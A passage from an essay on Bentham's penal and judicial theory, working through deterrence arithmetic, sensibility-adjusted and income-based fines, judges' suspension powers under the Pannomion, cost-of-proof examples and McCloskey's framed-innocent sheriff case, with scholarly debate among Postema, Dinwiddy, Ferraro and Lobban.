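Suppose a grocer's false weight cheats each customer of 1, and an inspector proves a single sale. If the grocer has probably made 300 such sales, Rule 9 requires a penalty above 300. The court would then be punishing him for 299 more frauds without evidence of any particular one, whereas Rule 7 doesn't require it to believe anything about the thief beyond the theft it has proved. A grocer who bought his false weights that morning would receive the same penalty as one who had used them for years, and would struggle to prove that the earlier sales never happened.

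Using both rules in full would also count the unpunished thefts twice. If the courts punish one theft in ten, a habitual thief can expect about one conviction for every ten thefts. Under Rule 7 the penalty for one theft is 1,000, which cancels the profit from all ten. If the court added the nine unproved thefts and then multiplied by ten for uncertainty, the penalty would be 10,000. Bentham gives no formula for combining the two rules, so a legislator who wanted only to make theft unprofitable would have to choose one. Rule 7 seems the better choice, since it reaches the same figure as the other rule without accusing anyone of unproved crimes.

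### Certainty against severity

The economist Gary Becker put this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model in his article "Crime and Punishment" (1968). In the model, a person who commits a crime has an expected utility of

*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* is the money value of the punishment, and *Y* is the person's income including the proceeds of the crime. He commits the crime if this is higher than the utility he would get by staying honest. If every unit of money matters to him equally, the result is the same as Rule 7: crime pays unless *p × f* is greater than the profit.

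Becker then looked for the government policy that would minimize the total of the harm done by crime, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Constables are expensive, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the treasury. The government can therefore save money by catching fewer thieves and fining each of them more. One chance in a hundred of losing 10,000 has the same expected cost as one chance in four of losing 400, and it requires far fewer constables. But few thieves have 10,000, and prison costs the government a great deal. The *Rationale* uses the same arithmetic to recommend the opposite, making punishment more certain so that it can be milder.

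The evidence favours the *Rationale*. Becker himself reported that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to a change in the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks. In 2013 the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and found much more consistent evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. Almost all the evidence on certainty concerned the chance of getting caught, and lengthening sentences that were already long seemed to add little deterrence. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, also noted growing evidence that longer terms have only a limited further deterrent effect, although he cited research suggesting that harsher prison conditions do deter.

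One explanation is Bentham's view that some people have "irritable" minds, meaning that near pains influence them too much compared with distant ones. If a young thief discounts the future at 50 per cent a year, a year in prison starting ten years from now weighs less than 1 per cent as much as one starting today.

These findings favor the thief who has to pay 1,000. The only reason for the extra 600 was to keep the threat effective when the courts punish few thieves. If a harsher punishment hardly strengthens the threat, most of the 600 causes needless suffering, which Rule 5 forbids.

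A harsher penalty may even weaken the threat. Sverdlik finds an argument in the *Rationale* that prosecutors, witnesses and jurors may refuse to help convict someone who faces too harsh a penalty. Suppose that raising the penalty from 400 to 1,000 cuts the chance of punishment from one in four to one in ten. The expected penalty is 100 either way, so the threat is no stronger. How often this happens is uncertain, and Romilly's figures on pickpockets did not settle the question.

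### Adjusting the sentence to the offender

The rules so far apply to anyone who steals a roll of cloth, but Rule 6 takes account of the individual thief. Bentham observes that the same punishment can cause different people different amounts of pain, and says the circumstances affecting their sensibility "ought always to be taken into account". He intended this rule mainly for the judge. The *Rationale* points out that a fine too small for a rich man to feel would ruin a poor one, and that a prison term that ruins a man of business might kill an old man.

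Draper quotes Leon Radzinowicz, a historian of English criminal law, who credited Bentham with urging what French writers later called the individualisation of punishment. Bentham wanted the legislator to decide how much pain the punishment for a theft should cause, and the judge to study the thief to find out which sentence would cause that much. A hardy thief should therefore get more punishment than average, and a frail one less.

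Some punishments make this harder than others. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham calls a punishment "unequable" if the same amount of it can cause very different amounts of pain. Banishment is an example, because some people don't care whether they ever see the place they were banished from again. According to Sverdlik, the *Rationale* makes the same complaint about hanging, because some of the worst criminals were thought to fear it less than a lifetime of hard labour.

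Chapter VI of Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists thirty-two circumstances that affect sensibility. Twenty-four, such as health, knowledge, religious feeling, money and family ties, affect it directly. Bentham calls the other eight secondary: sex, age, rank, education, climate, lineage, government and religious profession. These work only through the direct ones, but they are easier to see.

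According to Bentham, the legislator can provide in the code for circumstances that affect a whole class of people in much the same way, but the judge has to deal with those that vary from person to person, because the judge can meet the people concerned.

| Who deals with it, and how | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| Legislator, in the code | Bodily imperfection, insanity, sex, rank, climate, lineage, religious profession, perhaps age |
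| Judge, by inquiry | Health, strength to some extent, usual occupations, money, ties of affection |
| Judge, from outward signs | Knowledge, intellectual powers, firmness and steadiness of mind, and moral, religious and sympathetic feelings |

For the last group, Bentham tells the judge to rely on the secondary circumstances. Sex, age and rank can indicate firmness of mind, and lineage can indicate sympathies and antipathies. He claims women generally feel pleasure and pain more than men and have less firmness of mind, and people of higher rank feel more than those of lower rank. He also claims that a person of African descent born in England is "a very different being, in many respects" from someone of English descent. He gives no evidence for these claims beyond common opinion, and they are largely the prejudices of his time.

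Bentham turned to such signs partly because he did not trust a person's visible distress. He noted that Oliver Cromwell was hard-hearted yet wept a great deal. Other writers of the period disagreed about whether sensibility should matter. In a note, Kolber contrasts Immanuel Kant, who thought that proportionate punishment should allow for the special sensibilities of the higher classes, with Beccaria, who held that punishment should be measured by the harm done to the public, not by the criminal's sensitivity.

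Even an accurate average would be a poor predictor of how much one person suffers. Suppose a month in prison causes men of high rank 12 units of pain on average and other men 10, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. If we pick one man from each group at random, the man of lower rank will suffer more about 36 per cent of the time. A judge who shortens the sentence of every man of high rank by a sixth will equalise the averages but still treat many individuals wrongly. Courts that use group statistics in sentencing face the same problem today, even when those statistics are accurate.

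So Rule 6 works best for circumstances that a judge can investigate directly. A doctor can examine a sick thief, and a court can ask what he earns and whom he supports. But Bentham's judge has to rely on common beliefs about people of the thief's sex and rank to assess his inner feelings, which account for much of the difference between prisoners.

### Fines that rise with income

Money is probably the easiest of the thirty-two circumstances to measure. A common way to represent its diminishing value is to measure utility by the natural logarithm of what a person has. The pain of a fine is then:

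*pain = ln(money before ÷ money after)*

Taking 400 from someone who has 2,000 causes ln(2,000 ÷ 1,600), or about 0.22 units of pain. Taking 4,000 from someone who has 20,000 causes the same amount, because both people keep four-fifths of their money. A fine of 400 would cause the richer person only about 0.02 units. The result depends on how fast the value of an extra unit of money falls as a person gets richer. With the *Green Book*'s exponent of 1.3, the richer person's fine would have to be about 7,000 to cause as much pain as the poorer person's fine of 400.

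Some countries already set fines in roughly this way. A court that uses day fines chooses a number of units according to the seriousness of the offence and sets the value of each unit according to the offender's income. If a unit is one-hundredth of monthly income, a fine of twenty units is 400 for a person who earns 2,000 a month and 4,000 for a person who earns 20,000. Kolber describes a 2002 case in which Finland fined a Nokia executive about $100,000 for riding a motorcycle at 46 miles an hour in a 30-mile zone. Nobody measured how much the executive minded, but Kolber thinks a fraction of income is a good first approximation. England and Wales introduced a similar system, called unit fines, in 1992 and abolished it the next year. Kolber cites an account of how politicians and the press made the fines look unfair by comparing the sums of money.

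Bentham would have had the judge look at more than income. By pecuniary circumstances he meant a person's means in proportion to his wants, including those that come from dependants, spending habits and sudden needs such as medical care. Suppose two people each earn 2,000 a month, but one needs 500 for necessities and the other, who has children, needs 1,500. A fine of 400 reduces the first person's spare money from 1,500 to 1,100 and the second person's from 500 to 100. If we apply the logarithm to spare money, the fine hurts the parent about five times as much.

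Income-based fines also suit some offences better than others. A rich thief suffers less than a poor one from losing 400, but he also gains less from stealing 100. If the courts punish one thief in four, a fine of a little over 400 makes the expected loss greater than the gain for both. Fining the rich thief 4,000 would equalise their pain, as Rule 6 requires, but Rule 5 forbids it because it is far more than is needed to deter him. Becker similarly argued that fines should depend on the harm done and not on the offender's income. Speeding is different because a rich man may enjoy a fast ride as much as anyone, so his fine has to rise with his income to outweigh that pleasure.

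### Equal sentences and equal suffering

Kolber's main subject is prison, where equalising pain is much harder. He imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison difficult and unpleasant. Kolber argues that their punishments are the same only in name. He compares ordinary sentencing to an imaginary punishment called truncation, in which a blade sweeps toward the offender six feet above the ground, beheading very tall offenders but passing over short ones.

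The argument is a problem mainly for retributivists who believe that offenders deserve to suffer in proportion to the seriousness of their crimes. If Sensitive suffers more than Insensitive for the same crime, at least one of them is not getting what he deserves. Kolber also claims, more generally, that nobody should knowingly cause serious distress without justifying it, and that a theory of punishment that leaves out part of the distress cannot justify all of it. Some object that courts can't measure suffering. He replies that they already estimate pain and anguish when they award damages for injuries, even though claimants have an incentive to exaggerate.

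Kolber also imagines Hoity-Toity, a wealthy man of leisure who will find prison much worse than Insensitive, who has always lived in cramped rooms. Making them suffer equally would require a shorter sentence or a better cell for Hoity-Toity. The principle that justifies higher fines for the rich would then also justify releasing them from prison sooner, which is hard to accept. Kolber does not recommend this, but he argues that retributivists must either accept it or stop claiming that equal terms are proportionate punishment.

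Kolber thinks the problem is easier for utilitarians, because they don't owe offenders equal punishments and can weigh the benefits of adjusting sentences against the drawbacks. Deterrence depends on how bad people expect prison to be. If Sensitive didn't know how badly he would cope, his extra suffering did nothing to deter him. Bentham makes a similar distinction when he says that the apparent punishment does all the good and the real punishment "does all the mischief". Unless other people learn of Sensitive's distress and are deterred by it, a utilitarian has good reason to reduce it.

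Retributivists have replied that suffering is the wrong measure of punishment. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, accept that people react differently to the same punishment but deny that this matters much to the design or justification of retributive punishment in a liberal democracy. Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, and Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, defend related positions. On an objective measure, such as loss of liberty, Sensitive and Insensitive receive equal punishments because each loses four years of freedom. Markel had argued elsewhere that punishment is the state's way of confronting an offender with his wrongdoing, and a court can express the same condemnation to both men.

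This seems a good answer to the demand for equal suffering, but it is weaker against Kolber's point about justification. If a doctor warns the judge that a small cell will torment a claustrophobic prisoner, the judge can't reasonably dismiss the warning just because everyone loses the same amount of liberty. The judge can, however, order a larger cell or treatment without trying to make all prisoners equally miserable. Kolber later argued in *Unintentional Punishment* that some leading theories of punishment require the state to reduce the suffering it intends to inflict to allow for some of the suffering it does not intend.

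Reducing the sentence of someone who suffers unusually badly is also easier to defend than increasing the sentence of someone who copes well. Rule 6 requires both, and so does the goal of equal suffering. Kolber notes that prisoners usually adapt, so a second prison term tends to hurt less than the first, and a retributivist who wants equal suffering might have to make the second one longer. In another of his examples, the law fixes the punishment for arson at 500 units of suffering, which Sensitive reaches after two years in prison and Insensitive after three. Bentham could say that the third year is necessary because two years would not frighten people like Insensitive, but Insensitive would then spend another year in prison for the same crime because he bears it better.

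## The judge in Bentham's own legal system

Rule 6 lets a judge fit the sentence to the thief. But a court must first decide whether the accused took the cloth, and in other cases it must decide who owns a field or owes a debt. Scholars disagree about whether Bentham wanted judges to settle those questions by adding up pleasures and pains. The dispute began in 1986, when the philosopher Gerald Postema argued in *Bentham and the Common Law Tradition* that Bentham did.

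In *Direct and indirect utilitarianism in Bentham's theory of adjudication*, Ferraro (2010) distinguishes two ways for a judge to follow the principle of utility. A direct utilitarian judge decides each case in whatever way seems likely to produce the most happiness. An indirect utilitarian judge instead applies general rules that a legislator chose because following them should produce the most happiness. Anyone who uses a language model to decide disputes must also choose between these two approaches.

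The two judges may disagree even about a simple debt. A carter who owns £100 borrowed £20 from a merchant who owns £10,000, and now he refuses to repay it. If we measure welfare by the logarithm of wealth, as we did for fines, paying would lower the carter's welfare by about 0.22 units and raise the merchant's by only about 0.002. A judge who considered only these two people would cancel the debt. A careful direct judge would also ask what other lenders will do when they hear of the ruling. If they stop lending to carters, and a hundred carters lose 0.003 units each, the total loss is 0.3 units and the debt should stand. An indirect judge does not have to estimate any of this, because the code requires debtors to repay and the legislator considered the effects on lending when writing it.

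### Judge-made law and the Pannomion

Much of English law in Bentham's day was common law, which judges had built up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. Bentham called it "judge-made law" and objected that people often could not know what it required until a court applied it to them. In *Truth versus Ashhurst*, a pamphlet he wrote in 1792, he compared the judges to a man who trains his dog by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it.

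Common law arguably treats people as individuals. *Postema and the Common Law Tradition* (Lobban, 2022) describes how Sir Edward Coke, a leading judge of the early seventeenth century, saw law as a trained form of reasoning that lawyers practised in court to resolve particular disputes. Much of the law on accidents developed in a similar way, as courts decided after each injury whether anyone had done wrong. A judge who works like this can pay close attention to the two people in front of him. Bentham objected that those people could not have known beforehand what the law required of them. For example, a man who digs a ditch beside a road cannot learn from such law how high his fence must be until somebody has fallen in and a court has decided the case.

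The young Bentham thought that strict adherence to precedent might help, since people could then at least rely on what the courts had done before. His lasting remedy was the Pannomion, which was to include penal, civil, procedural and constitutional codes. *Bentham’s Concept of Security in a Global Context* (Kaino 2009) notes that he aspired to be the legislator of the world. *Utility and Democracy* (Schofield 2006) lists the places where he hoped a government would accept his offer to write a code, from the United States and Russia to Greece and Tripoli.

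Bentham wanted people to be able to consult the code without a lawyer. It would use everyday words as far as possible, arrange offences by the kind of harm they do, and print the legislator's reasons alongside the rules. He did not expect anyone to learn all of it. He thought the size of the whole code did not matter to a miller who could afford and understand the laws that concern millers.

The code mattered so much to Bentham because losing what one has counted on is painful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that losing something usually hurts the loser more than gaining it pleases the winner. A logarithmic utility function gives this result for two people of equal wealth. If each owns £1,000 and a court moves £500 from one to the other, the loser's utility falls by 0.69 and the winner's rises by 0.41. Bentham based a rule for all property law on this idea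 and called it the disappointment-prevention principle. Under it, the law should protect legitimate expectations before it pursues other ends, except where the public interest clearly requires otherwise, as with taxes for vital services or the seizure of property in a famine, usually with compensation.

The merchant's £20 shows why Bentham needed a separate principle to protect expectations. If happiness rises with the logarithm of wealth, the money always adds more to a poor debtor's happiness than to a rich creditor's. But the merchant expected repayment when he made the loan, as all lenders do. Lenders can learn what to expect from a published code, and a judge who departs from it disappoints people who planned their affairs around it.

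### The surgeon of Bologna

Even a good code will sometimes give a bad result. Bentham used an old example from medieval legal scholarship. A law of Bologna imposed the death penalty on anyone who shed blood in the street, and a surgeon had operated on a patient there. The wording of the law covered the surgeon, although no sensible lawmaker could have wanted to execute him.

Bentham's *Constitutional Code*, the plan of government he worked on for much of his last decade, has a procedure for such cases. Every judge makes an Inaugural Declaration promising never to substitute his own will for the legislature's, even when he thinks a law "inexpedient". The declaration allows one exception, a power of suspension that the legislature has given him. The procedure below includes some details that Ferraro takes from an earlier manuscript on the Scottish courts.

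1. The judge declares what the law requires as it stands.
2. He suspends the execution of that decision and does what is necessary to prevent irreparable damage in the meantime.
3. He proposes an amendment to the legislature.
4. The legislature accepts or rejects the amendment. If it accepts, the judge applies the amended law to the case that prompted it.

Bentham called the power to suspend the "sistitive function" and the power to propose a change the "eventually-emendative function". A judge who thinks the law will do harm in a case has a duty to use them. Bentham writes that suspension is then "on his responsibility, rendered incumbent on him", and Ferraro points out that in Bentham's vocabulary responsibility means liability to punishment. So a judge who foresaw the harm to the surgeon and sent him to be executed without using these powers would himself commit an offence.

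In the manuscript, Bentham explains why he would not simply let the judge acquit the surgeon. A judge who enforces whatever the sovereign wants, regardless of the people's welfare, is a tool of tyrants. A judge who ignores the sovereign's will and follows his own opinion of the people's welfare is a despot, because what he does "is not judicature, but sovereignty". Suspension was Bentham's "middle course" between the two.

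Aristotle's judge supplies what the lawmaker would have said, so he makes an exception for the workshop owner with the flood pump at once. Bentham's judge holds back the closure order and writes to the legislature. Ferraro notes that in an earlier work Bentham allowed a "liberal" interpretation, in which a judge goes beyond the text to apply what the legislator clearly meant. In the *Constitutional Code*, however, he wanted to avoid "strained construction in judicature", because each strained reading would add a little more judge-made law. He thought France had suffered from the lack of an amending institution. According to a passage quoted in *Adjudication under Bentham's Pannomion* (1989), the historian John Dinwiddy's reply to Postema, commentaries had buried Napoleon's codes within a dozen years.

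The amended law applies to an act the surgeon committed before the amendment, and Bentham criticized judge-made law for this same retroactivity. He accepted it here as the lesser evil. Executing the surgeon would violate public expectations more than changing the law would, because people expect their government to carry out useful laws and not to kill a man over a badly chosen word.

That answer is convincing when the amendment saves someone. But Bentham also mentions harm from words left out of a law. A judge might find that a man has done something harmful that the penal code omits, and propose an amendment that would make him punishable. The man relied on the code, as he was entitled to, and punishing him would seem to cause the sort of disappointment that the code was supposed to prevent. Bentham's concern for public expectation gives the legislature a reason to refuse, since everyone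 else relies on the code too. It would have been safer to let amendments apply retroactively only when they help the accused.

How often judges would use the power also matters, and that depends on how broadly the duty to suspend is read. On a broad reading, the duty arises whenever the judge disapproves of the result on utilitarian grounds, so a direct utilitarian could refer almost every close case. Lobban reads it narrowly. He quotes Bentham's description of cases "where through oversight, a clause, or a word" has entered a law against its general design, and concludes that Bentham meant to solve a rare problem. The surgeon's case fits this description, but the carter's does not, because a law that makes poor debtors repay rich creditors contains no such oversight, whatever the judge thinks of the result. The narrow reading also seems necessary if people are to rely on the code, since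 a merchant who knew that any judge might refer his case to the legislature could not count on getting his £20.

Postema raised a further objection in an afterword to the 2019 second edition of his book. Drawing on the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, he argued that politics may distort how the law is interpreted because the procedure leaves one person's fate to a political body. He thought something like Aristotle's equity would have avoided this. Lobban answers that Bentham's constitution contained elaborate safeguards against misrule, and that the legislature would debate the change in public.

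Publicity would probably protect a popular surgeon, but it might not protect a hated one. According to Schofield, Bentham's legislature is a single chamber that voters elect every year, so its members would decide the case with an election at most twelve months away. The judge has heard the surgeon and has explained in the proposed amendment what seems wrong with applying the law to his case. But the legislators make the final decision, and they would only have read about him unless they chose to invite him.

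### Titius, Sempronius and the cost of proof

Bentham gave judges far more freedom over procedure. He divided law into substantive law, which fixes people's rights, duties and penalties, and "adjective" law, which governs how courts put substantive law into effect. The direct ends of adjective law are to prevent wrong decisions and to prevent failures of justice, where the law goes unenforced. Its collateral ends are to prevent delay, vexation and expense when these are needless or outweigh the good the proceedings can do.

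The two sets of ends often conflict, and Bentham thought no general rule could settle which should prevail, because circumstances vary without limit. He therefore wanted the judge to weigh them separately in each suit. English courts excluded whole classes of evidence, such as hearsay, but Bentham's judge could admit any evidence unless the trouble of getting it outweighed its value. In his *Principles of Judicial Procedure*, written in the 1820s, Bentham said that among the rules of his procedural code there was "not one that is meant to be regarded as inflexible".

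Ferraro quotes Bentham's example explaining the exception. Titius dumps a barrowful of rubbish at the side of a turnpike road, for which the penalty is five shillings. The only witness, Sempronius, has since gone to the East Indies to make his fortune as a writer (then the term for a clerk). Bentham asks who would think of dragging Sempronius home, or of making anyone pay for the voyage, for the chance of collecting five shillings from Titius.

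Bentham gives no figures beyond the five shillings, but he names the quantities that the judge should consider: the harm a wrong decision would do, how much more likely it becomes without the evidence, and the cost of obtaining the evidence. We can combine them in a rule. The court should call the witness if

*q × M > C*

where *M* is the harm of a wrong decision, *q* is the amount by which the testimony lowers the chance of one, and *C* is the delay, vexation and expense, all in the same units.

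Suppose that letting Titius off does 50 shillings' worth of harm, because it may encourage other people to dump rubbish, and that Sempronius's testimony would reduce Titius's chance of escaping by 80 per cent. The testimony is then worth 40 shillings, or £2. If the voyage and the damage to Sempronius's career come to £300, the court should let Titius go. If Sempronius had only moved to the next village and would lose two shillings by attending, the court should call him. If the charge were murder, and letting a murderer go free did £5,000 worth of harm, the testimony would be worth £4,000 and Sempronius would have to sail home.

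| Charge | Where Sempronius is | Value of testimony | Cost | Call him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping rubbish | East Indies | £2 | £300 | No |
| Dumping rubbish | Next village | £2 | 2 shillings | Yes |
| Murder | East Indies | £4,000 | £300 | Yes |

Whether Titius is fined for dumping rubbish thus depends on where his witness lives. Letting him off does him no wrong, since he has no right to be fined, and the public loses very little. It also leaves the substantive law unchanged, because the judge has decided only that obtaining this proof would be too burdensome, not that dumping rubbish is harmless or that Titius deserves an exception.

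The result is more troubling if Sempronius could clear Titius. Suppose a passer-by swears that he saw Titius with the barrow, but Sempronius knows it was another man. A wrongful fine might do Titius 20 shillings' worth of harm, including the insult. By the same arithmetic, the court should fine him without hearing the only person who could prove his innocence. Bentham's term "misdecision" covers wrongful convictions as well as wrongful acquittals, so the test itself gives Titius no priority over the taxpayer who would pay for the voyage.

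Most people would probably accept that for five shillings, but they might not for a fine of £200. If the loss hurt Titius only as much as its face value, the testimony would be worth 0.8 × £200 = £160, less than the £300 it costs. But £200 was several years' wages for a labourer, and Ferraro notes that the judge should consider the circumstances that affect a person's sensibility when estimating the harm of a wrong decision. If losing £200 would do a poor Titius as much harm as £1,000 in the judge's units, the testimony is worth £800 and the court should wait for the ship. The calculation therefore responds to his circumstances, but it gives him no right to his witness independent of the result, as with the workshop owner's hearing.

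The judge's freedom from technical rules under Bentham's system helps in another way. An English court might have refused a letter from Sempronius because nobody could cross-examine him on it. Bentham's judge could read the letter, allow for that weakness, and save nearly all of the £300.

Bentham was strict about the penalty for dumping rubbish but flexible about how to prove the offence because, according to Lobban, substantive law and procedure serve different purposes. Substantive law aims directly at the greatest happiness, and people plan their lives by it. Procedure exists to carry out the substantive law, so a fixed procedural rule that defeats this purpose has little to recommend it. Bentham had seen people with good cases lose on technicalities, while lawyers and judges, whom he called "Judge & Co.", grew rich from the complications. Lobban remarks that Bentham's plan, with clear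 substantive rules and flexible procedure, was in many ways the reverse of English practice.

### The Equity Dispatch Court

Bentham's proposal for a new court in London is the hardest of his texts to reconcile with the idea of an obedient judge. The Court of Chancery had grown up in the Middle Ages to give relief from the rigid common law. By the eighteenth century its own procedures had become even stricter and slower, and by the 1820s it had a notorious backlog. In 1829 Bentham proposed an Equity Dispatch Court to clear it. The subscription he opened to support the plan failed, but he published a complete bill for the court in 1831.

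A single judge would hear the parties and could issue any orders needed to speed up the suit, punish people who disobeyed them and reward people who complied. Bentham told suitors that the judge could disregard "any rules" on which the old court had based its proceedings. The judge would decide every matter of law by the disappointment-prevention principle. He would imagine himself in each party's place, ask whether a given result would make him feel disappointed, and estimate whose expectation was stronger. His decisions would not bind later courts.

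For instance, Anne has worked her uncle's farm for twenty years because he promised to leave it to her. A month ago her cousin Robert learned that a mistake in the will gives it to him. Robert is poorer and would gain 150 units of welfare from owning the farm, compared with 100 for Anne. Losing the case would cause Anne 30 units of disappointment and Robert 5.

| Who gets the farm | Benefit of owning it | Loser's disappointment | Total |
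|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Robert | 150 | 30 | 120 |

If all four figures are counted, the farm should go to Robert, but Bentham's judge compares only the disappointments, so Anne keeps it. The principle serves as a proxy for utility because disappointed expectations usually matter a great deal, both to the person concerned and to everyone who hears about the case. But in the Dispatch Court it also limits what the judge may count. The judge may not consider Robert's poverty, and could not consider the wishes of twenty neighbours if they preferred him as a farmer.

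This is closer to individualised judgement than anything else in Bentham's plans for the courts. The judge hears both people and asks what they actually expected. Their conduct also carries some weight, because Anne has good reason to expect the farm after working for twenty years on a promise of it. The weak point is estimating disappointment, because a stubborn claimant who has convinced himself that he is right may feel more of it than a modest one with a better case, and a judge who measured only the feeling would reward him. Bentham's principle protects legitimate expectations, but once the old rules are gone the judge has little besides his own sense of fairness for deciding which expectations are legitimate.

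### Three readings of Bentham's judge

Postema took the Dispatch Court as a model for Bentham's judges in general. On his reading, the Pannomion was a fairly small set of broad rules that judges could use to learn what people were likely to expect, but did not have to follow. On this view, citizens should follow the rules because people need common rules to coordinate their plans. A judge hears a dispute after the event, when coordination is no longer the problem, so he should look first at the reasons behind a rule and depart from the rule when those reasons do not support it. Postema also relied on Bentham's statement, in his work on evidence, that when enforcing a law does more harm than good, "the law ought rather to remain unexecuted".

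Postema saw that this would be a problem for Bentham. Once citizens notice that judges depart from the code, they can no longer plan by it, and the code no longer serves its main purpose. Postema thought the problem lay in Bentham's own theory, but his critics took it as evidence against Postema's interpretation.

Dinwiddy argued that Postema had confused procedure with substantive law. The *Constitutional Code* forbids judges to set aside a law and provides the power of suspension for laws that work badly. It makes suspension a duty and never mentions setting the law aside as an alternative, though Postema had treated both as options. Dinwiddy also held that Bentham designed the Dispatch Court for a country without a code. The rules that its judge could ignore were those of the English equity courts, which contradicted one another so often that they protected nobody's expectations.

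Ferraro accepts most of this but rejects Dinwiddy's claim that the Dispatch Court was in no way a model for courts under the Pannomion. He points out that Bentham had advocated flexible procedure for over twenty years, called it the "natural" system in contrast to the "technical" one, and used the same terms for the Dispatch Court. The court therefore shows how judges should conduct a case under the Pannomion, but not how they should decide who wins, because the disappointment-prevention principle has a different consequence once a code exists. Citizens then base their expectations on the code, so judges must apply it to avoid disappointing them.

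| | May a judge set aside the substantive law? | Is the Dispatch Court a model for courts under the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Postema, 1986 | Yes, when utility requires it | Yes |
| Dinwiddy, 1989 | No, he may only suspend it and propose a change | No |
| Ferraro, 2010 | No, he may only suspend it and propose a change | Yes for procedure, no for substantive law |

Ferraro's division explains the texts best. For example, the remark about leaving a law unexecuted concerns cases like that of Titius, where obtaining proof is too burdensome. It does not support a judge who has all the proof he needs but refuses to apply a law because he dislikes it. Ferraro also argues that Bentham thought of most laws as commands, which is hard to reconcile with a code made up of advice to judges, and that no text shows he wanted the code to consist of a few broad principles.

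A notice on the Legal History Blog, *Postema's "Bentham and the Common Law Tradition"* (2019), describes the book as an attempt to reconcile Bentham's commitment to utility in making decisions with his insistence on the will of the lawmaker. In the afterword to the second edition, Postema gave up much of his original solution. Lobban reports that he conceded there is "no compelling textual evidence" that Bentham wanted to reject inflexible rules in every area of law. He also accepted that the Dispatch Court may not represent Bentham's wider views and that the power of suspension ends with a decision by the legislature.

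He still thought that Bentham was sometimes inclined to extend his dislike of fixed rules to parts of the substantive law, and that he never drew a sharp line between the two kinds of law. But he also dropped the idea that judges and citizens should treat the code differently. On his revised view, both should read its rules together with the published reasons for them, and neither should treat the rules as conclusive.

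Postema's remaining evidence includes a passage, which he calls mysterious, where Bentham suggests that the Dispatch Court might serve as an experiment in the "eventually-emendative function". Lobban cannot see how the court's way of judging relates to amending a code. The link may be another of the judge's powers. According to Ferraro, the judge could issue new laws, which took effect unless Parliament or the monarch disallowed or suspended them within seven days. This is a faster version of proposing an amendment, and it leaves the legislature in control. If Bentham had this power in mind, the passage fits Dinwiddy's side of the argument better than Postema's.

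Lobban discusses stronger evidence, an early essay in which Bentham allows a judge to depart from a settled rule when the benefit is obvious to both the judge and the public. Such a departure would not upset expectations, because people would already expect it. This looks like direct utilitarian judging, but it applies to few cases. Lobban also points out that a rule whose harm is obvious to everyone is the kind of rule the legislature should amend under Bentham's later procedure.

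### What is left for the judge to calculate

On the better-supported reading, Bentham kept the general sum out of verdicts under a good code. His judges still calculate a great deal. They weigh the cost of evidence, adjust punishments to the people who suffer them, and have to foresee a law's effects before they can ask the legislature to change it. Bentham left room for all these calculations when he wrote that a judge might keep the calculus "in view". None of them allows a judge to find against someone merely because others would gain more than that person would lose.

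The owner of the noisy workshop would therefore do better under the Pannomion than he did in the table. If the code permits his noise, the judge has to rule for him, even though closing the workshop would produce 60 more units of happiness. On Lobban's narrow reading, the judge could refer the case to the legislature only if the permission got into the code by mistake. The neighbours could ask their representatives to change the law for the future. The owner would then have notice, and the new law would apply to every other workshop too.

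This protection has two limits. First, it depends on a good code, and Bentham never finished the Pannomion and no country enacted it. His proposal for the Dispatch Court shows that he was prepared to let a judge weigh feelings directly where the existing law was bad enough. Second, Bentham bound the judge to the code because departures from it disappoint and alarm people who rely on it. A departure that nobody else discovered would disappoint only the person who lost by it, and the remaining pains might be small enough for a direct utilitarian to accept. Bentham wanted courts open to the public, which would at least make such a departure hard to hide.

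## Punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot

Bentham's reasons for holding judges to a code have little force when an official breaks the law and nobody finds out. In 1957 the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey described the best-known case of this kind. He imagined a sheriff in a town where a rape has turned white residents against their black neighbours. Most people believe a particular black man is guilty, but the sheriff knows he is innocent. Framing him would calm the town, while continuing to look for the rapist would probably lead to deadly riots.

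### The sheriff's sum

Suppose a riot is 80 per cent likely and would kill ten people. If the sheriff frames the man, the court will hang him. The police will also stop looking for the rapist, who may attack someone else, and we can count that risk as half a death.

| Expected harm, in deaths | Keep searching | Frame the man |
|---|---|---|
| Riot | 8 | 0 |
| Execution | 0 | 1 |
| Rapist still free | 0 | 0.5 |
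| Total | 8 | 1.5 |

Framing the man leads to 6.5 fewer expected deaths than not framing him, and it would still lead to fewer if the chance of a riot were only 16 per cent. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) argued that utilitarianism, interpreted consistently, requires unjust punishments that ordinary moral opinion rejects.

The sheriff most obviously breaks the demand that a court judge people on their own conduct, since the man he frames has done nothing. He also forges the evidence, and the man gets a hearing that can't change the verdict. Bentham's calculus does take account of the man's circumstances, but only as they affect total welfare. If the sheriff could choose between two innocent men, then by this calculus he should frame the one without children, because fewer people would grieve.

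Courts also convict innocent people by mistake, but would acquit them if they knew the truth. The sheriff knows that the person is innocent, but this doesn't change his calculation of total welfare.

### If the secret gets out

Utilitarians often reply that the truth would come out and that nobody would feel safe afterwards. In *Bentham*, Hanafy (2021) attributes this reply to Bentham, who thought that punishing the innocent was mostly useless and that, where it was useful, the harm from the insecurity it caused would outweigh the benefit.

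Suppose discovery would do as much harm as 50 deaths, through new riots and a collapse of trust in the courts. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, it adds the equivalent of 10 deaths to the expected harm of framing the man, and the sheriff should keep searching. If the chance is 5 per cent, it adds only 2.5, and he should frame the man. The two options tie at 13 per cent. On this reply, then, whether the sheriff may frame the man depends on how well he can keep the secret. Critics whom Hanafy cites object that sacrificing an innocent person is wrong in itself, whether or not it endangers anyone else.

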